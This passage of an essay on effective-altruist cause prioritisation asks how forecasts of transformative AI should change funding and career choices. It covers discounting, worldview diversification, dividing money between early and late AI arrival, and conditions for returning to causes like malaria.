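Nets and pandemic preparedness are robust because each keeps about 60 percent of its value in its worse case, while the law and the AI research keep at most 10 percent. But robust work limits regret only in the last column, where pandemic preparedness has the smallest worst regret. It also does the most good on average there if the chance of early AI is between about 33 and 58 percent. If AI research is worth 5, it has the smallest worst regret, and neither robust project is the best on average at any probability of early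 AI. Someone who expects AI research to do that much good gives up a lot by choosing robust work.

The table flatters the law, because AI might also arrive in 2035. For work whose benefits stop when AI arrives, a better estimate is

expected value = sum over years t of b(t) × P(no transformative AI by year t),

where b(t) is the good the work would do in year t. With a 40 percent chance of AI by the end of 2030 and 70 percent by the end of 2040, the law keeps roughly two fifths of its value. Lizka and West suggest a simpler rule that takes 10 percent off the expected effect each year, which leaves about a third. When they applied a discount of this kind to an analysis of animal campaigns in Poland, it cut the median time for which companies' commitments would stay relevant from 37 years to 9.

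*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* uses a similar calculation to recommend that funders who expect AI soon give more to quick projects, such as pain relief medicine. In one of its examples, quick projects do five times as much good as slow ones in the first year but only a quarter as much in the long run, and the best allocation shifts towards quick projects as AI gets closer. This helps a funder choose projects within global health or animal welfare, but not decide whether to switch to AI safety.

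### Undercut and outweighed

AI undercuts a cause if it makes the work pointless, and outweighs it if the work keeps its value but AI work does more good. In the second case, the other work could still be the wrong choice. Clatterbuck and her co-author argued only against undercutting, and said that comparing the overall value of causes was too large a project for one post. A commenter objected that they had left out the main argument for working on AI, which is that AI matters so much.

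Clatterbuck replied that they had wanted a manageable question. She agreed that their question wouldn't matter much if AI always outweighed other projects and never undercut them, but she doubted that this was generally true. She also said that people should consider what they are good at and what others are already funding. The commenter accepted that AI undercuts some projects, but still found it very plausible that AI outweighs nearly all other projects, and saw nothing in the post to suggest otherwise.

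The commenter has the stronger argument. Bednets keep most of their value in the table, but AI research is still worth far more if its value is 5. Clatterbuck's best reply is that AI can make some other work more valuable, as with the ingredients for biological weapons. She also suggested that if AI led to a technology that made factory farming crueller, campaigns to ban it would look much better. Lizka and West were sceptical of the second example because such bans would probably take years to win. Even work that becomes more valuable has to become valuable enough to compete with AI research, and the post didn't try to show that it would.

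Another commenter made the more moderate claim that AI might reduce the expected value of other causes by 50 to 90 percent. Work on factory farming that kept 30 percent of its value could still be worth doing, but funders might have good reason to move a lot of money to AI. Clatterbuck agreed that the chance of AI solving a problem could take "chunks" out of a project's value, but didn't want to replace one blanket rule with another.

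She was right, because the figure fits some projects much better than others. If the chance of early AI is 40 percent, a project that becomes worthless when AI comes early, and is otherwise unaffected, loses 40 percent of its expected value. To lose more, it must also lose value when AI comes in the 2030s or later. The welfare law does, and loses about 60 to 70 percent overall. Bednets lose about 16 percent, and pandemic preparedness gains value. With these numbers, the law produces about 0.5 to 0.65 units on average, less than the 0.92 from AI research even on the less hopeful view. Pandemic preparedness produces 1.14, so a funder who took 70 percent off everything outside AI would reject the law and, wrongly, the pandemic work too.

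### When the answer is too convenient

People advised to choose robust work may decide that they are already doing it. Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, imagines Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares more about human welfare, he tells her that the opera is best for that too. She has reason to suspect that he just likes opera, because what is best for one purpose is rarely best for a very different one.

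An animal advocate is in a similar position if she learns that AI may arrive by 2030 and concludes that her existing campaign is also the best way to make its arrival go well. Clatterbuck and her co-author suggest several ways other causes could help, such as adding research on animals' capacities to AI training data, or building international cooperation on pandemics that governments could also use in an AI crisis. They claim only that this work would contribute, not that it is the most effective way to help, and a reader could easily miss the difference. One commenter feared that people would slightly adjust their current work and ask whether it was useless, when they should ask whether they could do much more good elsewhere.

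*Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (Conrad, 2026) shows how hard it can be for funders to ask whether their work would keep its value if AI arrived soon. Chris Conrad funds work on alternatives to meat, and thinks there is at least an even chance of transformative AI within one to six years. He urges funders like himself to support projects that would still be useful if timelines are short. For instance, if AI speeds up research on meat grown from cells, regulation could become the main obstacle, which would make policy work more valuable. A commenter found it strange that someone with his timelines would not reconsider whether to work in the field at all. Conrad agreed and said he had been thinking about it for months. He argued that grantmakers have an advantage in the field they know, but admitted that personal identity was also a reason for staying,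 and wondered whether his advice was "a form of being in denial".

His argument about expertise may well be correct. An experienced funder of meat alternatives could do more good in that field than as a beginner in AI safety. But to find out, he would have to compare the two jobs, not just improve his current grants. He could also check how rigorous his test is by counting how many of his existing grants fail it. If a funder shifts her estimate of when AI will arrive by ten years and still finds every project she supports robust, she probably hasn't tested them rigorously.

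AI advocates can make the same mistake. In a comment, *The future will be weirder than that*'s author suggested, without much confidence, that the best thing animal advocates could do was campaign for a pause in AI development. That conclusion would be convenient for someone who already wanted a pause.

### Whether small changes in timelines should matter

In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore (2025) argued that people spend far too long on forecasts. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI until it is safe to continue. She argued that a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth following. She had seen people abandon projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse.

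Suppose a project would do 1 unit of good in 2027, 2 in 2028, 3 in 2029 and 4 in 2030. Its leader fears that AI will arrive at the start of 2030, before the project's most productive year, and she overlooks the good it would do by then. She spends the first half of 2027 finding a quicker project that does 2 units a year. If she is right about the date, the new project does 5 units of good, while the old one would have done 6. If AI comes a year later, the new project does 7 units instead of the old one's 10.

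Elmore is right about small changes. In the less hopeful version of the comparison, pandemic preparedness remains the best choice on average if the chance of early AI rises from 40 to 45 percent. But a rise from 20 to 40 percent changes the best choice from the welfare law to pandemic preparedness. Benjamin Todd, who was working on an AI guide for 80,000 Hours, made a similar distinction in the comments. He didn't want people to adjust their plans every month, but he thought timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many effective altruists to reconsider their plans.

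A revised forecast can also move AI's expected arrival past a fixed deadline. The commenter tlevin noted that timelines affect whether the current American administration will make the key decisions about AI, and whether someone has time for graduate school. Another commenter, OscarD, pointed out that a person who wants to influence one political party should lean further towards the Republicans if transformative AI is likely before January 2029. Even a short delay, from late 2028 to early 2029, could change which politicians that person needs to know.

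Elmore considers a pause robust because the demand stays the same however fast AI advances. Some readers doubted that the campaign was equally robust. One, calebp, said he would want to know how soon a frightening AI accident might happen and how quickly to spend the campaign's money. David Kristoffersson cited the researcher Carl Shulman's worry that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when it mattered most. Elmore replied that the public needs to know about the idea before an accident happens, and that campaigners gain influence by using what they have. Neither side offered evidence from past AI campaigns, so the disagreement remains open.

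Elmore's argument mainly covers AI that arrives sooner than expected. If transformative AI would otherwise arrive in 2060, a five-year pause starting in 2028 would hold back useful products and might do little for safety, because researchers would spend it studying systems very unlike the dangerous ones. The campaign could still leave behind laws and organisations that prove useful later, but she would need to show that they were likely to last thirty years.

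## Dividing resources and deciding when to change course

A funder with $100 million a year has to divide it between AI and causes such as malaria and farmed animals, and also divide the AI money between work that would help if transformative AI arrived in 2028 and work that would help if it arrived in 2035 or 2045. People often confuse the two decisions. A movement could give AI 80 percent of its money and still be well prepared for a late arrival, if much of that money paid for slow research. It could also give AI 20 percent and spend all of it preparing for 2028.

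### Between AI and other causes

Open Philanthropy split its money between causes, a practice it called worldview diversification. Karnofsky (2016) defended the practice in *Worldview diversification* while he was the organisation's executive director. A worldview here is a set of assumptions about values and facts that makes some kinds of giving look much better than others. Open Philanthropy put significant money behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

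*Worldview diversification* does not base its case for dividing resources on fear of failure. Investors spread their money partly because going bankrupt is much worse than having a poor year. A funder whose grants do no good suffers nothing comparable, so the paper accepts that risk as long as the grants also have a chance of doing a great deal of good.

Diminishing returns are a better reason. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification*, from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, guessed that giving ten times as much to one cause might do only twice as much good. On a curve like that, good is proportional to m^0.3, where m is the money. Suppose the curve holds for both AI safety and global health, and that at equal budgets an extra dollar does three times as much good in AI safety. The best ratio between the two budgets is then

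3^(1/0.7) ≈ 4.8,

so AI safety should get about 83 percent of the money. Beyond that point an extra dollar does more good in global health.

The same curve gives very little to a cause that looks far worse. *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?*, a critique of Open Philanthropy's budgets, uses the funder's own figures to compare its cage-free campaigns with GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. The campaigns looked perhaps a hundred times better per dollar, even after an adjustment for weaker evidence. With a gap that large, the curve would give GiveDirectly about 0.1 percent of the money. But the estimate assumes that we shouldn't heavily discount the interests of animals, and many thoughtful people do.

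Disagreements like that are now the main argument for dividing resources. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews, which respectively favour measurably improving people's lives, especially the poorest people's; preventing rare catastrophes; speeding up scientific progress; and helping animals. Coefficient thinks there may be no neutral scale for comparing them, so it generally funds each according to how credible it finds that worldview overall. It accepts that this won't do the most good by any single standard, and admits that its position is philosophically controversial.

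Karnofsky had earlier supported the idea with a thought experiment in which people with different values had to agree on rules before knowing which of them would end up rich. They would probably agree that whoever got the money should spend some of it on the others' priorities. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) suggested dividing capital into "buckets", one for each worldview. Their sizes would depend on how likely each worldview was to be right, how much was at stake if it was, and what people holding the different worldviews might agree was fair. Coefficient now says it has no precise formula.

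Very little of this is about when AI will arrive. A funder who is confident of her values and unsure only about the date can compare the average good that each cause does, so the claim that values can't be compared gives her no reason to split her money. But a funder who splits her money for moral reasons also limits her losses if AI comes late, because the share she gave to malaria work will still have saved lives.

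Coefficient Giving is expanding that share. It said in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that it would spend faster across the whole portfolio in 2026 and 2027, and it asked the groups it funds for more ambitious plans. In October it added that any equity from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies would go directly to the Against Malaria Foundation. This would help malaria work if the companies prosper but would not protect it if they collapse.

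#### Whether a small movement needs to hedge

Effective altruism may be too small to need to divide its resources among causes, because the rest of the world would still fund other causes if every effective altruist worked on AI. Coefficient Giving partly agrees. It thinks that smaller donors and donors with a strong conviction can sensibly stay within one area, but that it should itself diversify because it is large enough to support several causes.

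The objection is weakest where nobody else would fund the work, as may be true of bednets or farmed animal welfare. Effective altruists could more safely leave a programme that a government would take over.

Small donors also have less reason to assume their choices won't affect how the movement divides its money if many others follow the same advice. One person moving $10,000 from malaria to AI hardly changes that division, but ten thousand people doing so after reading the same essay would move $100 million.

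The rest of the world's spending also doesn't preserve what effective altruists know. Karnofsky hired staff to work on many causes partly because a funder can then change direction if its views change. A movement with no global health researchers left would have to rebuild that knowledge from scratch.

MacAskill wants the movement to continue with older causes like global health and animal welfare, and to add work on the welfare of AI systems, the danger that AI lets a few people seize power, and the governance of space. A growing movement can take on new causes without dropping old ones more easily than a graduate can, because a graduate can take only one job.

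### Between early and late arrival

Ord thinks a hedged portfolio can give early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared if AI arrives early. But he sees many more calls for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, which is partly why he suspects that people working on AI have begun to bet on short timelines. Effective altruists can't justify such a bet by saying that their movement is small. They are a tiny part of global health but probably a large part of AI safety, so if they neglect work for the 2040s, few others will do it.

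In his Forethought essay, Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. A book that needs five years to have any influence therefore keeps 80 percent of the value it would have had if AI weren't coming. Ord might regret writing it, but it is still worth writing if, without AI, it would do more than 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8) as much good as his best quick project.

Shorter timelines weaken the case for the book. On the middle estimate given earlier, AI has a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 30 percent chance of arriving in the ten years after that. Spreading the 30 percent evenly gives about a 43 percent chance by the end of 2031, when a book begun now would be having its effect. The book therefore keeps 57 percent of its value, so it has to be about 1.75 times as good as the quick project to be equally worth doing.

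Ord adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so a year of direct work may do more good today. This sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late. If the current neglect made the quick project 1.5 times as valuable, the book would have to be 1.9 times as good on Ord's forecast and 2.6 times as good on the middle forecast. He guesses that an option which takes five to ten years and looked best before timelines were considered would still be best about half the time.

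Slow projects can do well because they compound. Giving What We Can began in 2009 and had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before the essay, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord picked these successes with hindsight, and plenty of organisations founded in 2009 must have come to nothing. But anyone who judged either project after three years would have missed most of its value.

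#### MacAskill and Taylor's estimates

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor tried to estimate how the value of AI work depends on when AI might fully automate AI research. They considered three dates by which this might happen, the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and estimated the leverage for each without accounting for its probability.

They treat two aims separately. The first is to prevent AI from taking control from humans, and its value is

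fall in the chance of a takeover × value of the future without one.

The second is to improve the future if no takeover happens, and its value is

improvement in that future × chance of avoiding a takeover.

| Work | When it has most leverage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work against a takeover | Shorter end of 2 to 10 years | Experienced people can start now, and few others are working on it |
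| Funding work against a takeover | Longer end of 2 to 10 years | New groups need time to grow before they can use large sums well |
| Improving the future without a takeover | 10 years or more | Humans are more likely to have kept control |

If AI automates its own research by 2027, experienced people will probably be scarcer than money, and a funder will struggle to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars in so little time. If that happens in 2035 instead, the funder could first help to build organisations and train researchers, and might be able to hire AI systems to do safety research. Effective altruism has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight more years at that rate would leave it with two to six times its present resources, though MacAskill and Taylor warn that it could also fizzle out or drift from its values.

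The formula for preventing a takeover also needs a value for the future that people would keep. To estimate this, MacAskill and Taylor each guessed four probabilities and multiplied them:

| Chance, if AI hasn't taken over | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
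| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They reflect and bargain well | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The future is 29 percent more valuable in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's numbers, and 54 percent more valuable on MacAskill's. So a researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in 2035 would have to cut it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that well-informed researchers and policymakers could achieve this larger cut, but are less convinced that funders could.

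Nearly all of the difference comes from the third and fourth rows. If the values in those rows stayed at their 2027 levels, the advantage of 2035 would shrink to about 4 percent in Taylor's estimates and 6 percent in MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers in both rows "illegible guesses".

The estimates for 2045 are lower, at 0.14 and 0.043, mainly because of China. Taylor gives China a 10 percent chance of gaining a decisive lead over other countries if the date is 2027, and 50 percent if it is 2045. Both put the chance of extreme concentration of power at around half if China leads, much higher than if the United States leads. A reader who thinks American leaders are just as likely to seize power should raise the value of late arrival.

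MacAskill and Taylor initially expected later arrival to be better for the future but ended up unsure. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. Their results give a funder good reason to doubt that early arrival always has the most leverage, but they don't provide a basis for a precise budget.

#### A worked division

Suppose a funder gives early, middle and late arrival chances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. She thinks that work aimed at early arrival has 1.5 times the leverage of the rest, so the three values are 1.5, 1 and 1. These numbers are invented. She also assumes logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of a budget adds the same amount of good. If p is the chance of a period, L the leverage and s the share of her money, she wants to maximise

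sum of p × L × ln(s).

An extra dollar for a period adds good in proportion to p × L / s. If this value were higher for one period than another, she could do more good by moving a dollar to the period where it is higher. The best division therefore makes the value equal for all three periods, so each share is proportional to p × L. The products are 0.45, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.15, so the shares are 39, 35 and 26 percent.

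With the same leverage, the three estimates of AI timelines reached earlier give quite different divisions (rounded, so a row may not add up to 100):

| Chances of early, middle and late arrival | Early share | Middle share | Late share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% (the example) | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| 15%, 35%, 50% (low estimate) | 21% | 33% | 47% |
| 40%, 30%, 30% (middle estimate) | 50% | 25% | 25% |
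| 70%, 20%, 10% (high estimate) | 78% | 15% | 7% |

This gives a rough test for Ord's worry. In the example, hedging adds 9 percentage points to the share of effort that goes to early arrival. For a 70 percent share to count as a hedge, people in the field would need to believe that early arrival had a 61 percent chance, or that it had 5.4 times the leverage. If they believe neither, they are betting on early arrival.

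She doesn't need to get the shares exactly right. Compared with the best division, giving each period a third of the money would be equivalent to losing 1.3 percent of her budget. Putting 80 percent into early arrival and 10 percent into each of the others would be equivalent to losing a third of it. The assumption about returns also matters little here. On Good Ventures' curve, where returns diminish more slowly, the shares would be about 42, 35 and 23 percent. But if returns didn't diminish at all, she should put everything into early arrival.

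A single researcher can't divide their work across every AGI timeline and doesn't have to, because different people in the field can work on each. In a field of 100 people, 39 could work on early arrival, 35 on the middle period and 26 on late arrival. In May 2026, Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, similarly told Qureshi, one of its podcast hosts, that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. His scenarios ranged from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. A senior government official has influence now, while a new graduate may have far more in ten years. The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, another interview with Todd, suggests asking when your own impact will peak instead of when AGI will arrive.

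Letting people choose the timeline that suits them only works if someone looks at the total. Out of a hundred people, 80 may end up working on scenarios in which transformative AI arrives in 2028, especially if the most prominent advice focuses on that date. Ord asks funders, careers advisers and movement builders to think about the whole portfolio. Nobody seems to have counted how much AI safety work assumes early arrival and how much assumes late arrival, and a funder could pay for a count fairly cheaply.

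Some work is also useful in more than one period. MacAskill and Taylor expect that people who do urgent research now could move on to other problems if AI came later. But some work that would be useful in 2045 cannot wait. An AI safety community in China would take many years to build, and someone who might hold national office in 2040 may need to run for a state legislature soon.

### Setting conditions for going back

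Investors sometimes place a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell a share if its price falls to a set level, so that they can make the decision calmly, before they are losing money. A funder or organisation that moves to AI can similarly write down in advance a measurable sign that the plan is failing, a date for checking it, the person who will decide, and a way to return to its earlier work.

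In its March 2025 strategy announcement, 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about AI's likely progress or the organisation's own influence, so that it could react quickly. It didn't specify what those signs would be. It also said it would have a reasonably high threshold for changing course and would revisit its priorities after 2025.

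Neither does the organisation's biggest later decision. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The manager's reason was that new models had improved faster than expected. The post does hint at a condition, since it says that jobs in other areas would become relatively more important if AI reached a plateau. It calls a plateau very unlikely but doesn't define one. (80,000 Hours also issued a strategy statement in May 2026, which PulseAugur's *80,000 Hours prioritizes AI safety careers to tackle existential risks* summarises, and anyone relying on the organisation should check there for warning signs.)

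In 2025, a forum reader had asked 80,000 Hours for a firmer public promise, tied to AI investment or a benchmark, but didn't specify a level for either. The benchmark is the better trigger, because investment could collapse while the models kept improving, and the promise would then require 80,000 Hours to leave AI at the wrong time.

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted in mid-2025, suggests that people worried about AI should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if January 2028 feels "basically like it does today". It doesn't ask anyone to stop before then. In the author's view, the community has tried for two decades to frighten people into action, which makes sense in a sudden emergency but is exhausting in a slow one. The post also suggests that some of the fear may come from early childhood trauma rather than from AI, a claim the author admits would be hard to disprove.

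| Plan | Sign | Date | Who decides | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' announcement, 2025 | Promised but not named | Review after 2025 | The organisation | Old articles stay online |
| Forum reader's proposal, 2025 | Investment or a benchmark, levels blank | 2030 | The organisation | Return to the broader focus |
| *Consider chilling out in 2028* | Whether things feel the same | January 2028 | Nobody in particular | Pause and discuss |
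| 80,000 Hours' job board, 2026 | A plateau, undefined | None | The board's manager | Junior jobs, links to other boards |

The 2028 post admits that it has no clear definition of "basically like it does today" and asks readers to help write one. That vagueness could make the condition useless. AI has changed so much since mid-2025 that few people in January 2028 are likely to say things feel the same, even if transformative AI is still decades away.

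The first commenter raised a different objection, that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and few expected anything terrible by 2028. The commenter estimated that 2028 would be the wrong test for about 80 percent of registered predictions. This is a fair objection to using one date for everybody. Someone who left her job because she expected AI in 2027 should reconsider in January 2028, but a funder who expected it in the mid-2030s would have learned much less by then.

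Wiblin gives a reason to check at the end of 2030. He expects that by then the AI industry will be using so large a share of the world's chips that it can no longer grow by taking them from phones and games consoles. If AI hasn't automated its own research by then, he thinks it would be reasonable to expect slower progress. The same commenter also saw the end of easy growth in computing power as the key moment to reconsider.

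A donor who leaves malaria for AI safety at the end of 2026 could write conditions like these:

- **Sign:** no AI system has run an ordinary shop at a profit for a year without a human manager, and no leading AI company has handed most of its research over to AI.
- **Date:** 31 December 2030, with an earlier check at the end of 2028.
- **Decision-maker:** a named friend who works in neither field and has seen the original reasons.
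- **Way back:** a tenth of her giving stays with malaria programmes throughout.

The shop condition comes from Wiblin, who said that AI-run shops competing successfully with human managers would convince him that AI was close to doing whole jobs. The condition about AI companies covers the other route, in which AI speeds up research before it can run a shop. She goes back only if both fail, so one disappointing experiment won't be enough. She should also write down now what she would count as evidence that a deliberate slowdown had caused the delay. The 2028 post raises this problem too, since anyone could say that the *AI 2027* scenario failed to come true because so many people read it.

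Keeping the option to return to an earlier cause costs money. Suppose that a foundation moves $20 million a year from global health to AI, and that keeping its small global health team would cost $1 million a year, or $4 million over four years. If it returned to global health without the team, its first two years of grants would do only half as much good, a loss equivalent to $20 million. If the chance of a return is 60 percent, the expected loss is $12 million, so the team is worth keeping. It would not be worth keeping if the chance were below 20 percent.

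80,000 Hours would find it harder to return its job board to other causes than the current listings make it seem. The board still lists junior jobs in global health and animal welfare, but partly because 80,000 Hours hopes that people who take them will build skills and later work on AI. Since the 2025 shift, about 88 percent of the board's users have clicked only or mostly on AI-related jobs, and 8 percent only or mostly on others, so serving other causes again would mean rebuilding much of that audience. Better safeguards are the board's links to Probably Good, Animal Advocacy Careers and the EA Opportunity Board, and the decision to keep listing jobs for people who study which causes matter most. 80,000 Hours also worked with the other boards so that they could keep supporting the organisations it used to list.

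Firm conditions also help with a problem Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours described, which is how people can stay open to changing their minds while pursuing their chosen plan with enough focus to be effective. A donor who has fixed a date for her next review can ignore most of the forecasts that appear before it.

### When the date moves and the plan stays

A friend of the 2028 post's author compared talk about the threat of AI to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise for ever. Each year people say the danger is close, and the next year they say so again. The author predicted that people in 2028 would say timelines had turned out a little longer than they thought, but that AGI was now really close.

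80,000 Hours seems to have responded somewhat more readily to shorter timelines than to longer ones. It kept its strategy when its forecast moved later in early 2026. In July 2026 its job board manager thought transformative AI quite plausible within "the next 5 years", or by 2031, and narrowed the board further towards AI.

That doesn't prove bad faith, since much the same work can make sense under either date and the manager named the particular AI models that had prompted their change of mind. But 80,000 Hours hasn't said which forecast would lead it to do less AI work. If evidence for short timelines always increases that work and evidence against them never reduces it, the forecasts aren't guiding the plan.

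Still, a forecaster's median date can move later just because AI didn't come early, even if she hasn't changed her mind about anything else. On the middle estimate of 40, 30 and 30 percent, the median falls in 2034 if the chance for 2031 to 2040 is spread evenly. If 2030 ends without transformative AI, the 40 percent is gone and the other two periods have a 50 percent chance each, so the median moves to the end of 2040. The median wait grows from a little over seven years in 2026 to ten years at the end of 2030.

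Her next decision shows whether she was following the forecast. In the worked division, half of her AI money was for early arrival on the middle estimate. That period is over by the end of 2030, and the same formula then gives half to 2031 to 2040 and half to later dates. If she only relabels 2034 as "early" and continues the same urgent projects, she hasn't changed her plan in response to the forecast.

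She should also reconsider how she divides resources between AI safety and malaria. In the earlier comparison, where AI safety work was worth 5 if AI came early, it was the better choice if the chance of early arrival was above 17 percent. If "early" means within about four years of the decision, that chance at the end of 2030 is 20 percent on the middle estimate, 16 percent on the low one and 27 percent on the high one. She should trust the low estimate more after the missed date, because it gave an 85 percent chance of a miss and the high one gave only 30 percent.

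With the forecasts so close to the threshold, her decision will depend mostly on whether 5 was the right value, which was a guess in 2026. By 2030 she can check whether four years of grants led any AI company to change what it did. If they didn't, she should go back to funding malaria work even if the forecast still favours AI.
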